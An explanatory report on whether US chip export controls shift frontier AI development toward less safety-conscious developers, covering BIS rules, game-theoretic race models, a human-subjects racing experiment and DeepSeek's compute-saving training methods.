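# Whether Compute Restrictions Shift Frontier AI Development Toward Less Safety-Conscious Developers

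## The claim, its parts and how chip restrictions work

A compute restriction is a rule that denies, caps or licenses access to compute, the processing power used to train and run artificial intelligence models. Specialised chips in data centres supply most of it. The best-known restrictions are the export controls the United States has imposed since October 2022 on AI chips and chipmaking machines bound for China. Their effect on AI safety is disputed. Critics say such rules shift influence over the most capable models to developers who take fewer precautions, or push the restricted developers to take fewer. Defenders say the rules keep less careful developers behind the frontier, and that the resulting lead allows time for safety work. The frontier means the most capable models at a given date and the few developers able to build them.

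The American government adopted the controls to keep the country's lead in advanced chips and to stop China from turning commercial technology to military use, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). The latest rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), is similarly meant to make it harder for companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. Any change in how carefully developers work would be a side effect of these controls.

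### Why training needs advanced chips

Training a model means adjusting its parameters, often many billions of numbers, as it processes huge amounts of text and other data. Most of the arithmetic is multiplying matrices, or tables of numbers, and many of these multiplications can run at the same time on the thousands of small cores in a graphics processing unit (GPU). *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) measured how fast these chips have improved since the mid-2000s and found that their speed at 16-bit arithmetic, a format common in AI, doubled every 1.43 years. On that trend, a chip three years behind the best runs at about a quarter of the speed, so a developer limited to it needs about four times as many chips to match the best, plus more electricity and networking.

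Demand for compute has grown even faster. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites estimates that the compute used in frontier training runs has doubled roughly every six months, a 350-million-fold rise over 13 years. The paper also explains why governments that want to control AI focus on chips. Outsiders can detect the buildings and power that large training runs need, sellers can refuse to supply chips, and regulators can count computing operations. Data and algorithms are much harder to restrict because anyone with a copy can make another.

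Few companies can make the hardware. Nvidia, an American company, designs the leading AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. *Explaining all the US semiconductor export controls*, a primer from early 2025, lists the other main suppliers: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States for memory, the American companies Synopsys and Cadence for design software, and ASML in the Netherlands for the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. Nearly all of these companies are based in the United States or allied countries, which gives Washington chokepoints. According to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, officials first cut off the chips, then the software and machines for making chips, and finally the components that China would need to build such machines itself.

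### How the controls deny access

Chip restrictions work mainly through licences. A company that wants to ship a controlled chip to China must apply to BIS for a licence, and its chances depend heavily on the review policy. Under a "presumption of denial" the applicant should expect a refusal, while under case-by-case review it has a real chance of approval. In January 2026 BIS (2026) moved chips of the class of Nvidia's H200 from presumption of denial to case-by-case review, which changed what Chinese companies could hope to buy even though the list of controlled goods stayed the same.

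To decide which chips need a licence, the rules use a measure called total processing performance, or TPP. Del Sozzo and colleagues give the formula:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply–accumulate operations per second) × (bit length of the operation)

The factor of 2 is there because each such operation consists of one multiplication and one addition. A chip that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, counting multiplications and additions separately, has a TPP of 300 × 16 = 4,800, the limit that BIS set in October 2022. That first rule restricted a chip only if it also exchanged data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, near-copies of its controlled chips with slower links, and sold them in China until BIS changed the test in October 2023. A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more now needs a licence whatever its link speed, and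 so does a chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 if it packs enough performance into its area.

Other rules depend on who the buyer is. The Entity List names organisations that need a licence even for goods others can buy without one. It covers only the organisations it names. The Congressional Research Service reports that Huawei, on the list since the first Trump administration, sold its Honor phone business in 2020. BIS did not list the new company, which resumed buying American technology. The foreign direct product rule extends American jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, so a factory in Taiwan may need a US licence to make a chip for Huawei. A cap limits the total a buyer or country may acquire. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have set such caps for most of the world, but BIS never enforced it.

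The Congressional Research Service dates the main steps up to August 2025, and Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026), a law firm's review, covers the months after that:

- **October 2022:** BIS requires licences for advanced AI chips, and many of the machines that make them, bound for China.
- **October 2023:** BIS catches the chips Nvidia had designed to fall under the limits.
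- **December 2024:** BIS adds high-bandwidth memory and puts 140 more organisations on the Entity List.
- **January 2025:** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, which it disowns in May.
- **April 2025:** The Trump administration requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip made for China.
- **August 2025:** BIS approves H20 sales, with 15% of the proceeds going to the government.
- **September 2025:** BIS extends the Entity List to companies at least half owned by listed ones, then suspends the change in November.
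- **January 2026:** BIS opens case-by-case review for H200-class chips.
- **November 2026:** BIS restricts chips for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of compute to Chinese companies.

BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension of the ownership rule until 10 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes a long-term expansion of the controls, "albeit in fits and starts". This unevenness matters when measuring the controls' effects, because the pressure on Chinese developers has varied a good deal. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculate that the best Nvidia chip legally available to China under the rules of early 2025 had 1/23.6 of the TPP of the best one sold in the United States. Permission to sell the H200 would bring the ratio to 1/3.54. Both figures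 rest on theoretical peak speeds and leave out memory, where the H20 is comparatively strong, so the practical handicap was probably smaller than the 1/23.6 ratio suggests.

A ban on sales does not by itself determine how much compute a developer ends up with. Ansari points out that the controls depend on abilities they do not provide, such as detecting chips diverted through third countries and stopping a buyer from renting the same chips or combining many weaker ones. In this report, "substitution" means replacing denied chips with rented computing, domestic chips, better algorithms or other models' outputs.

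### The claim as a chain

Critics of the restrictions make a causal claim with three steps. They argue that a restriction changes who has compute, that this changes which developers work at the frontier or how careful they are, and that overall risk therefore ends up higher than it would have been without the restriction.

The last clause is hard to establish because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the restrictions. AI has grown more capable and more dangerous since 2022 for reasons that have little to do with export rules, so a rise in risk over those years is not by itself evidence for the claim. A Chinese company that publishes a powerful model with weak safeguards might have done the same with all the Nvidia chips it wanted. The argument can also fail at its first step. If substitutes make up for every denied chip, the restrictions have shifted no compute,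 and the defenders' case fails along with much of the critics'.

This report judges how safety-conscious a developer is by its observable practice: whether it tests its models for dangerous abilities before release, publishes a safety framework and follows it, lets outsiders test its models, secures its model weights (the trained parameters) against theft, and reports incidents. A company may do well on one of these and badly on another. This definition ignores nationality, but the export rules sort companies largely by it. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the licence requirement applies to the subsidiaries of Chinese companies wherever in the world they operate. A company in Shanghai with excellent safety practice faces the same rule as a reckless one. A large part of the argument therefore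 depends on a factual question, how well the location of a company's headquarters predicts its safety practice.

### Composition and behaviour

A little algebra keeps the parts of the claim apart. Let sᵢ be developer i's share of all frontier work, and let rᵢ be the risk that each unit of that developer's work creates. Average risk per unit of frontier work is then

R = Σ sᵢ × rᵢ

Write s′ᵢ and r′ᵢ for the values under a restriction. The change in R splits exactly into two sums:

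R′ − R = Σ (s′ᵢ − sᵢ) × rᵢ + Σ s′ᵢ × (r′ᵢ − rᵢ)

The sum with the changing shares is the composition effect, which comes from work moving between developers who each stay as careful as before. The sum with the changing risks is the behaviour effect, which comes from developers becoming more or less careful.

For example, a careful developer might have r = 1 and a less careful one r = 3. These numbers and those in the table are illustrative; nobody has measured these quantities.

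| Situation | Careful developer | Less careful developer | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 70% of work, r = 1 | 30% of work, r = 3 | 1.6 |
| Less careful developer loses compute | 85%, r = 1 | 15%, r = 3 | 1.3 |
| It loses compute and drops precautions | 85%, r = 1 | 15%, r = 5 | 1.6 |
| It later outgrows its old share | 60%, r = 1 | 40%, r = 3 | 1.8 |
| Restriction falls on the careful developer | 55%, r = 1 | 45%, r = 3 | 1.9 |

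In the third row, the composition effect of −0.3 and the behaviour effect of +0.3 cancel. The more the restriction reduces a developer's share, the more that developer's r must rise to cancel the gain. If its share were 5% instead of 15%, its r would have to reach 13. Changes in the careful developer's conduct have a much larger effect because its share is 85%. A rise in its r from 1 to about 1.35 would also cancel the gain, and a fall would add to it. By this arithmetic, a modest change at the leading American companies could matter more than how Chinese companies react to the controls, which is the subject of much of the public argument.

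R is an average, so it doesn't reflect the total amount of frontier work. Suppose the careful developer still does 70 units of work while the restricted one drops from 30 units to about 12. The shares are again 85 and 15, but total risk falls from 160 to about 107, and the restricted developer's r would have to rise above 7 to bring the total back to 160. Defenders who say the restrictions buy time are referring to this slowdown as well as the change in shares.

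A more basic objection concerns r itself. Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, argue that compute is a poor predictor of danger, because small systems built for one task can do serious military harm on ordinary hardware. They cite Ukrainian forces, whose models are about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models and run on chips roughly a fourteenth as powerful as an H200. This kind of risk lies largely outside the sum because it does not come from frontier work. The example weakens the case that chip controls prevent weaponisation in general, but it is less relevant to the dispute over who builds the most capable models and how.

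### What the claim needs to be true

A restriction that denies compute to a less careful developer immediately shifts share of frontier development toward the others. If the others are more careful, this composition effect lowers risk. Critics can be right about such a restriction only if worse behaviour among developers, or a long-run gain for the restricted developer, outweighs this effect. Their claim could also hold for a restriction that falls on careful developers instead.

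If chip restrictions make a developer less careful, its behaviour should get worse after they take effect. Poor safety practice at a Chinese company proves little, since the company may never have tested much. Better evidence would be a company that cut its testing, or began releasing models it would once have held back, after losing access to chips, while comparable companies with enough chips did not. Internal documents or interviews that trace the decision to a shortage would strengthen the case. For the leading companies, the relevant evidence is whether they delay releases and test for longer when rivals are far behind, or carry on at the same pace.

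A long-run gain for Chinese developers is harder to establish, because China was pursuing self-sufficiency before the controls began. The Congressional Research Service dates its national plan for a world-leading chip industry to 2014, and American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion that year to $6.8 billion in 2021. Only progress beyond what this effort would have produced anyway counts against the restrictions. Evidence would include Chinese buyers switching to domestic chips because they could not get foreign ones, followed by domestic output large and good enough to raise Chinese developers' share of frontier work above its earlier trend. Del Sozzo and colleagues expect controls to fail in the long run and cite Britain's bans on exporting textile machinery, which did not keep the technology from American and European rivals. The comparison is reasonable, but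 a control that fails after twenty years may still have served its purpose if the dangerous period is shorter than that.

A restriction that falls on careful developers could raise the share of frontier work done by less careful ones, even if no developer changes its conduct. Limits on large training runs or new data centres inside the United States could have this effect if they bound the companies with the strongest safety practices and left others free. Evidence of it would be frontier work that those companies gave up and that less careful developers, at home or abroad, then took on. If nobody took it on, total risk would fall even though the average risk of the remaining work had risen.

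## Race models and an experiment on developers who fall behind

The behaviour effect depends on whether a developer that falls behind drops precautions and whether the leader uses its advantage to take more. Race models are small mathematical games in which rival developers trade off precautions against speed. They yield exact answers to both questions, but the answers differ between models. None of the models is based on observations of companies that ran short of chips. They are useful mainly for showing which facts about developers would settle the two questions.

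### A race in which care costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) sets out the model that later papers start from. Several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, so precautions lower it, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

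A team values its own safe success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity and runs from 0 (the team does not mind who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by a gap Δ. The leader wants to be as safe as it can while still winning, so its choice depends on how far the follower would go to beat it. If the leader's safety is s, the follower can draw level only by cutting its own safety to s − Δ, and winning on those terms is worth s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to undercut once s − Δ = s(1 − e), which gives the leader's safety level, up to a maximum of 1:

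s = Δ / e

If two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 and an enmity of 0.8, the leader's safety is the capability gap divided by the enmity, 0.4 / 0.8 = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50%. To match the leader's score, the follower would have to cut its safety to 0.1, for an expected value of 0.1. Letting the leader win is also worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the follower gains nothing by trying. Two teams with equal capabilities would take no precautions, and a leader ahead by 0.8 could take full precautions.

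The race is more dangerous when teams know where they stand. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and µ = 2, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give no chance of disaster when nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. The chance is 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when everyone knows everything. A team that doesn't know its position has to weigh a small gain in its odds of winning against a certain increase in danger if it wins, but a team that sees a rival just behind it knows how far it can cut safety to stay ahead. When capabilities are public, adding teams also raises the risk, because the top two are likely to be closer together. With e = 1 and µ = 1, the chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

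All the teams in this model have the same values and differ only in capability. The size of the gap affects the outcome, but it makes no difference which team leads, so the model has no composition effect.

### When dearer compute makes the outcome safer

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, brought compute into the race directly. Each developer buys compute and divides it between performance (X_p) and safety (X_s), with these results:

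performance: p = B × X_p^β

safety: s = A × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

The exponents β and α measure how quickly performance and safety grow with compute, and B and A measure how productive the developer is at each. The exponent θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a system safe as the system becomes more capable. The odds of avoiding disaster are s, so the probability of avoiding it is s / (1 + s). A developer's chance of winning is its share of total performance.

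When compute is more expensive, developers have less of it for safety work, but they also build weaker systems that need less safety work. For two identical developers, Jensen and colleagues find that a higher price makes the outcome safer if and only if θ is greater than α/β. Multiplying both uses of compute by a factor c multiplies s by c^(α − θβ), so cutting compute raises s when that exponent is negative. With α = β = 0.5 and θ = 2, halving all compute raises the odds of a safe outcome by about 40%. With θ = 0.5, it lowers them by about 16%. Developers use half as much compute for safety in both cases, but the need for safety work falls faster when θ = 2.

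Nobody has measured θ for frontier models. The paper cites one experiment in which helpful and harmless language models improved at similar rates as they got larger, which is weak evidence that θ is low.

Export controls raise the price of compute for only some developers. The nearest case in the paper is a subsidy to one of two developers. A large enough subsidy makes disaster almost impossible, because the other developer can no longer compete and the subsidised one can use its cheap compute for safety. Smaller subsidies can do harm. If each developer can cause a disaster on its own and θ is low, subsidising the more productive developer is worse than subsidising the less productive one, because the wider gap leads the less productive one to cut corners on safety. If θ is high, both are reluctant to spend on safety, and easing the competitive pressure on the more productive developer does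 more good.

In the model, subsidising the more careful developer is better if "careful" means believing that safety is hard to achieve, provided that the two developers' beliefs are far apart and only the winner can cause a disaster. If "careful" means expecting a disaster to do more harm, subsidising the *less* careful developer is better under many parameter values. A careful developer keeps most of its precautions when it trails, but a careless one drops them to catch up, so the careless one does less damage when it leads. This result challenges defenders of chip controls, who tend to assume that favouring the careful side must help. It is fragile, however, because Jensen and colleagues computed equilibria at many parameter values rather than proving their results, and in one variant, where safety was easier to produce and performance harder, the ranking of the two subsidies reversed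 at high θ.

### A safety threshold that rises over time

The two models above are one-shot games. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that each choose a development speed between 0 and 1 and can change it over time. The paper appeared in September 2026, when the heads of several American labs were calling for slower development. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g that is slower than the firms' top speed. Whenever the more capable firm's capability is above the threshold, both firms face a risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate β with its rival's.

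In the equilibrium that the paper calls pacing, a firm that is behind always goes at full speed. The leader runs ahead of the threshold for as long as that pays, possibly not at all and possibly forever, and otherwise pauses until safety or its rival catches up. Once the firms are level on the threshold, both move along with it at speed g. In the racing equilibrium both go at full speed forever. Which of these can last depends on λ, the effective hazard of racing:

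| Effective hazard λ | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing only |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing or pacing |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing only |

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case at 0.9, where both firms would do better if both paced. But a leader that slows while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. By slowing, it would gain a short period of safety but lose its lead. Both firms know that pacing together would be better, but each races because it expects the other to race.

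Public knowledge of capabilities is harmful in the one-move race of Armstrong and colleagues, but it helps when firms can respond to each other's cheating. A firm that keeps new models internal for some time can race unseen and build a lead before its rival reacts. For part of the middle range of hazards, firms can then sustain pacing only if the delay before release is short. An earlier paper by Fudenberg and Koh, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), considers firms that cannot restart once they stop. When the risk of disaster is high relative to profits, each wants to stop only if the other does, and poor monitoring turns the race into a war of attrition.

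### Prizes, pauses and the cost of catastrophe

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) asked how much faster competing labs go than they would under a common rule. In the model, three identical labs each choose what share of their compute to put into capability research, with 5% fixed for safety. Arriving earlier improves a lab's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any lab destroys every lab's stake.

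Gan compares the reduction in hazard that would persuade a lab to accept one more month of delay. Labs acting together would accept the month for a cut of 0.25 percentage points, which is simply the discount rate r. For a racing lab the figure is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

where N is the number of labs, κ the advantage of arriving a month earlier and π the prize's share of the industry's value. With three labs this comes to 8.3 points. Each lab counts only a third of the hazard it adds, which raises 0.25 to 0.75, and the contest for the prize supplies the other 7.5.

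In the main calibration, racing labs pass through the dangerous period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule lengthens the period to 69 months and lowers the chance to 6%. The period runs from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and uses them as illustrations. In this model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two labs and 81% with four. If all labs published their findings immediately, none could get ahead and they would slow to the pace under the common rule, but in practice labs publish late and incompletely.

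Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, are more hopeful about restraint without a common rule. They model two states that each either race towards superintelligence or pause. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of causing a catastrophe, a figure loosely based on surveys of researchers. If both states fear catastrophe enough, each pauses whatever the other does; if neither fears it much, both race. Intermediate levels of fear can lead to "Trust", in which each state will pause if the other does, or "Subversion", in which the leader pauses and the laggard races.

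Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from how much each party can lose in a catastrophe. In Gan's paper, labs can lose only their stake in the industry, so a 75% chance of losing it need not stop them. In Roussel and colleagues' paper, states can lose several times what they could win. Companies are probably more like Gan's labs, since a company cannot lose more than everything it has, although the people who run it can lose more than that.

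### What players did when they fell behind

Direct evidence on how followers behave is scarce. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform for research participants, and analysed the decisions of 338 of them in 172 pairs. Each participant played a company in a race against one rival. In every round both chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. After the fifth round, each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The choices also earned money, in units worth two pence:

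| Own choice | Rival chooses Safe | Rival chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The player with more steps at the end won a further 100 units, or £2, and tied players split this prize. A winner who had chosen Unsafe might then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the fraction of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. In the 60% group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing everything.

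Players chose Unsafe about 58% of the time overall, with an average of 64% in the lowest-risk group and 56% in each of the others. Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that players would be safer at 90% risk than at 60%, but players were not. Players' general appetite for risk, measured in a separate task, did not predict their choices either.

The finding in the paper's title comes from exploratory analysis that followed these null results. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step by which a player trailed multiplied the odds of choosing Unsafe by about 1.34. One step would raise an even chance of choosing Unsafe to about 57%. The estimate is barely significant by the conventional threshold (p = 0.048), and it is not significant (p = 0.113) if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimated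 effect changes sign, and players who were ahead were more likely to choose Unsafe again. In simpler regressions that ignore these interactions, being ahead is associated with slightly *more* Unsafe play, though not significantly.

The data therefore don't fully support the title. A rival's last move was a much better predictor. Among players who had just chosen Safe, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high if a rival level with them had just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.002).

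Even the weaker result may not apply directly to companies. Setbacks struck only winners, so a player certain to lose earned 1.4 units more in every round by choosing Unsafe, at no risk. A player well ahead stood to lose £2. These payoffs alone would produce some of the reported pattern, and they differ from those of a trailing company, which can still suffer lawsuits, regulation or lost customers after a bad release.

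How players fell behind matters even more. Under the rules, a player one step behind had chosen Unsafe exactly two fewer times than the rival. The trailing players had therefore been more careful, and part of what looks like fear of losing may be retaliation. Chip controls instead impose a handicap from outside, on developers whom supporters of the controls regard as less careful. An experiment closer to this situation would slow some players at random and make a third party bear some of the harm. This one also held the strength of competition constant and tested individuals playing for small sums, whereas decisions at a company would involve boards, engineers and governments. Its firmest lesson is that when a follower drops precautions, others may imitate it.

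### Slowing the follower from outside

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a restriction that lowers the follower's capability from 0.5 to 0.3 in the two-team case above widens the gap to 0.6, raises the leader's safety to 0.75 and cuts the chance of disaster from 50% to 25%. Lowering the leader's capability by the same 0.2 would instead shrink the gap to 0.2 and raise the chance of disaster to 75%. These two results are the simplest versions of the defenders' argument and of the warning against restricting the leader.

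In Gan's model, restricting one lab also reduces risk, but by less. When one of three labs is limited to 5% research, the others slow from 50% to 44%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 65%. Limiting all three to 5% would lower it to 40%. If the restriction is small, the rivals may speed up. They slow only if the prize is worth more than N(N − 2) times the value each surviving lab has even without winning, where N is the number of labs. Two labs always meet this condition, but with three the prize must be worth more than three times that value, and with four, more than eight times.

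In this model, a lab's speed depends only on its compute multiplied by the share it uses for research. A lab that lost half its chips could therefore almost make up for the loss by raising its research share from 50% to the maximum of 95%, leaving less compute for its customers. Gan does not let the lab take compute from safety instead. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), his companion paper on restraint between countries, also fixes the follower's safety programme in advance. Neither paper can therefore show whether a slowed developer would cut corners on safety, which is the critics' main concern.

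The thresholds of Roussel and colleagues show that the effect can depend on what the rivals would have done otherwise. The table applies their formulas to a winner-takes-all race with little technological uncertainty, in which a catastrophe costs three times the value of a safe win:

| Gap | Leader | Laggard | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Pauses if the laggard does | Pauses if the leader does | 0% or 15% |
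| 0.1 | Pauses if the laggard does | Pauses if the leader does | 0% or 15% |
| 0.2 | Pauses | Races | 5.7% |
| 0.4 | Pauses | Races | 1.1% |

A wider gap makes the leader more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If the two would otherwise have raced, slowing the laggard is a clear gain. If they were close enough to agree on a pause, slowing the laggard destroys that agreement and creates a new risk, though the risk is small if the restriction is severe enough to open a very large gap.

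A less expected result of Fudenberg and Koh's payoffs is that an outside limit on the follower's speed can have no effect on whether the leader does better by racing. They do not consider such a limit, but the case is easy to work out when the hazard above the threshold is a constant λ. Suppose the limit k is below g and the leader starts on the threshold. The leader earns 1 / (r − αg + βk) per unit of initial profit if it moves along with the threshold, and 1 / (r + λ − α + βk) if it races. Moving with the threshold earns more only when λ is above (1 − g)α, the upper of the two cutoffs, which does not depend on k.

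At a hazard of 0.9 with the numbers used earlier, two equal firms can keep each other to a safe pace, but a leader whose follower has been slowed will race. The leader gains nothing by holding back, because the follower goes as fast as it can whatever the leader does. Slowing the follower further would not change this.

These opposite predictions about the leader come from different assumptions about why it hurries. In Armstrong's race, speed has no value except to win, so a secure lead removes the reason to hurry. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms profit from every advance in capability, and by the same proportion however far ahead they are. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that in their own model, even a very large advantage need not make the favoured developer safe if developers value getting better AI sooner for its own sake. A company that sells access to its best model has customers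 waiting whether or not a rival is close, so competition is unlikely to be its only reason to hurry, though how much it contributes is an empirical question.

Whether a follower that falls further behind raises or lowers the overall risk depends on whether a developer can do serious harm without winning the race. Armstrong and Roussel count only the winner's precautions, so a follower that drops its own adds no danger unless it comes from behind to win. When Jensen and colleagues assume that any developer can cause a disaster independently, the follower's corner-cutting adds to the risk even if it loses, and a wider gap can make the world less safe even while the leader takes more care. Counting only the winner's precautions fits the risk of losing control over a system far more capable than any other, but it fits misuse poorly. A model several months behind the frontier can still help someone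 attack a computer network, so its developer's safeguards matter whoever wins.

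## DeepSeek's efficient models under chip limits

DeepSeek, a Chinese company owned by the hedge fund High-Flyer, is the best-known case of a developer making up for restricted access to chips with better algorithms. It released the language model DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and R1, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering, in January 2025. R1 matched OpenAI's equivalent model, and investors began to doubt that leading AI required enormous budgets. American technology shares at one point lost $1 trillion in value, according to *DeepSeek unveils its newest model at rock-bottom prices and with ‘full support’* (Gordon, 2026).

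DeepSeek trained both models on the H800, the chip that Nvidia designed with slower chip-to-chip links to fall under the October 2022 limits. Critics of the controls argue that the shortage led DeepSeek to use its chips more efficiently, so the controls strengthened the kind of rival they were supposed to hold back. Defenders reply that American companies can use the same methods on many more chips.

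### How the methods save compute and memory

V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them on each token, the short piece of text that a model processes at one time. It can do this because of its mixture-of-experts design. Each layer of a language model has an attention step, in which a token draws information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the token by itself. In most of V3's layers, DeepSeek replaced the single feed-forward network with a shared "expert" that handles every token and 256 smaller experts that each handle only some. A gate scores the 256 for each token, picks the eight with the highest scores and weights their outputs accordingly:

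output = token + shared expert(token) + Σ gᵢ × expertᵢ(token)

The weight gᵢ is zero for the other 248 experts, so the chips don't run them. Training compute depends on how many parameters each token uses, so training on a token takes about as much compute as it would in an ordinary model with 37 billion parameters.

The design reduces arithmetic but requires more memory and more traffic between chips. At one byte per parameter, V3's weights fill 671 gigabytes, and a server with eight H800s holds only 640. DeepSeek therefore spread the experts over 64 chips in eight servers, and each token's data had to travel to the chips that held its experts. According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), this traffic took about as long as the computation. DeepSeek's engineers sent each token to at most four servers and had chips compute on some data while other data was in transit.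 They also kept the experts about equally busy by slightly lowering the selection scores of overloaded experts after each training step and raising those of underused ones.

Multi-head latent attention saves memory when the model is writing. To produce a new token, the attention step needs a "key" and a "value" from every earlier token, and the chips keep these in a cache that grows with the text. V3 stores a short vector c for each token instead, and rebuilds the keys and values from it:

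c = W₁ × h, keys = W₂ × c, values = W₃ × c

Here h is the model's internal representation of the token, and the three Ws are matrices learned in training. The cache holds only c and a small extra key that records the token's position. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) reports that this shrinks the cache by up to 93.3%, so the memory that previously held one conversation's cache could hold about 15.

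DeepSeek also did most of V3's matrix multiplications with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This halves the memory the numbers need and in theory doubles the speed. TPP, the measure used in American export rules, does not reflect this gain because it multiplies speed by bit length, so it is the same for both formats.

Eight-bit numbers have a narrow range, so software has to scale each group of numbers to fit, and a single very large one can push the rest towards zero. To limit this, DeepSeek kept the groups small, with a separate scale for every 128 intermediate results and for every 128-by-128 block of weights. It also found that the H800 kept only about 14 bits of precision when adding up long series of 8-bit products, which caused errors of nearly 2% in one test. V3's software therefore moved the running totals to 32-bit storage after every 128 terms. DeepSeek kept attention,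 the gates and a few other sensitive parts at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss, a measure of prediction error, stayed within 0.25% of its level with 16-bit numbers.

### The comparison with Llama

V3's training took 2.788 million H800 GPU-hours: 2.664 million for the main run on 14.8 trillion tokens, 119,000 to teach it to handle longer texts and 5,000 for the final training that turned it into an assistant. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour, this comes to $5.576 million. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, set it against the 30.84 million hours on H100s, the unrestricted version of the chip, that Meta needed for Llama 3.1 405B, a model with similar or worse results:

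30.84 million / 2.788 million ≈ 11

By a rough count, V3's mixture-of-experts design accounts for nearly all of this gap. Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, so every token passes through all 405 billion parameters, 10.9 times as many as each token uses in V3. Both companies trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so Llama needed about 11 times as much arithmetic. Each chip did roughly the same amount of arithmetic per hour in both projects. V3's 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling seem mainly to have made up for slower links between chips and the traffic between experts.

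Mixture-of-experts was not new, however. In an earlier comparison, a mixture-of-experts model trained about seven times as fast as a dense model with the same compute per token. Sanderson and colleagues regard that comparison as more reliable than the elevenfold figure. V3 also came out five months after Llama 3.1. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, five months of ordinary progress would account for about 1.6-fold of the difference.

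The $5.6 million covers only V3's official training. It excludes earlier research and trial runs on architectures, algorithms and data, as well as the training of the R1-series model from which V3 learned some of its reasoning. It also excludes staff and any chips beyond the 2,048 in the training cluster. A rival repeating DeepSeek's work from the beginning would need much more than $5.6 million, although one that started from its published methods could skip many of the failed experiments. American officials have also alleged that DeepSeek relied on smuggled chips and on copying American models. If true, its algorithms would account for less of its performance at low cost.

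### What DeepSeek's later models show

DeepSeek's newer models are more efficient, but the company has also kept increasing the compute it trains with:

| Model | Released | Parameters | Used per token | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V3 | December 2024 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion |
| V4-Pro | April 2026 | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion |
| V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 552 billion in the main network | 8 billion when reading, 16 billion when writing | 45 trillion |

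V4-Pro's main training run took about three times as much arithmetic as V3's, by an estimate that multiplies the parameters used per token by the number of tokens. The largest savings were in running the models on long texts. With a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of the compute per token and 10% of the cache that its predecessor V3.2 needed, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). V4.1-Flash's cache takes 890 bytes per token, or 890 megabytes for a million tokens, compared with about 389 gigabytes at the rate of DeepSeek's first model.

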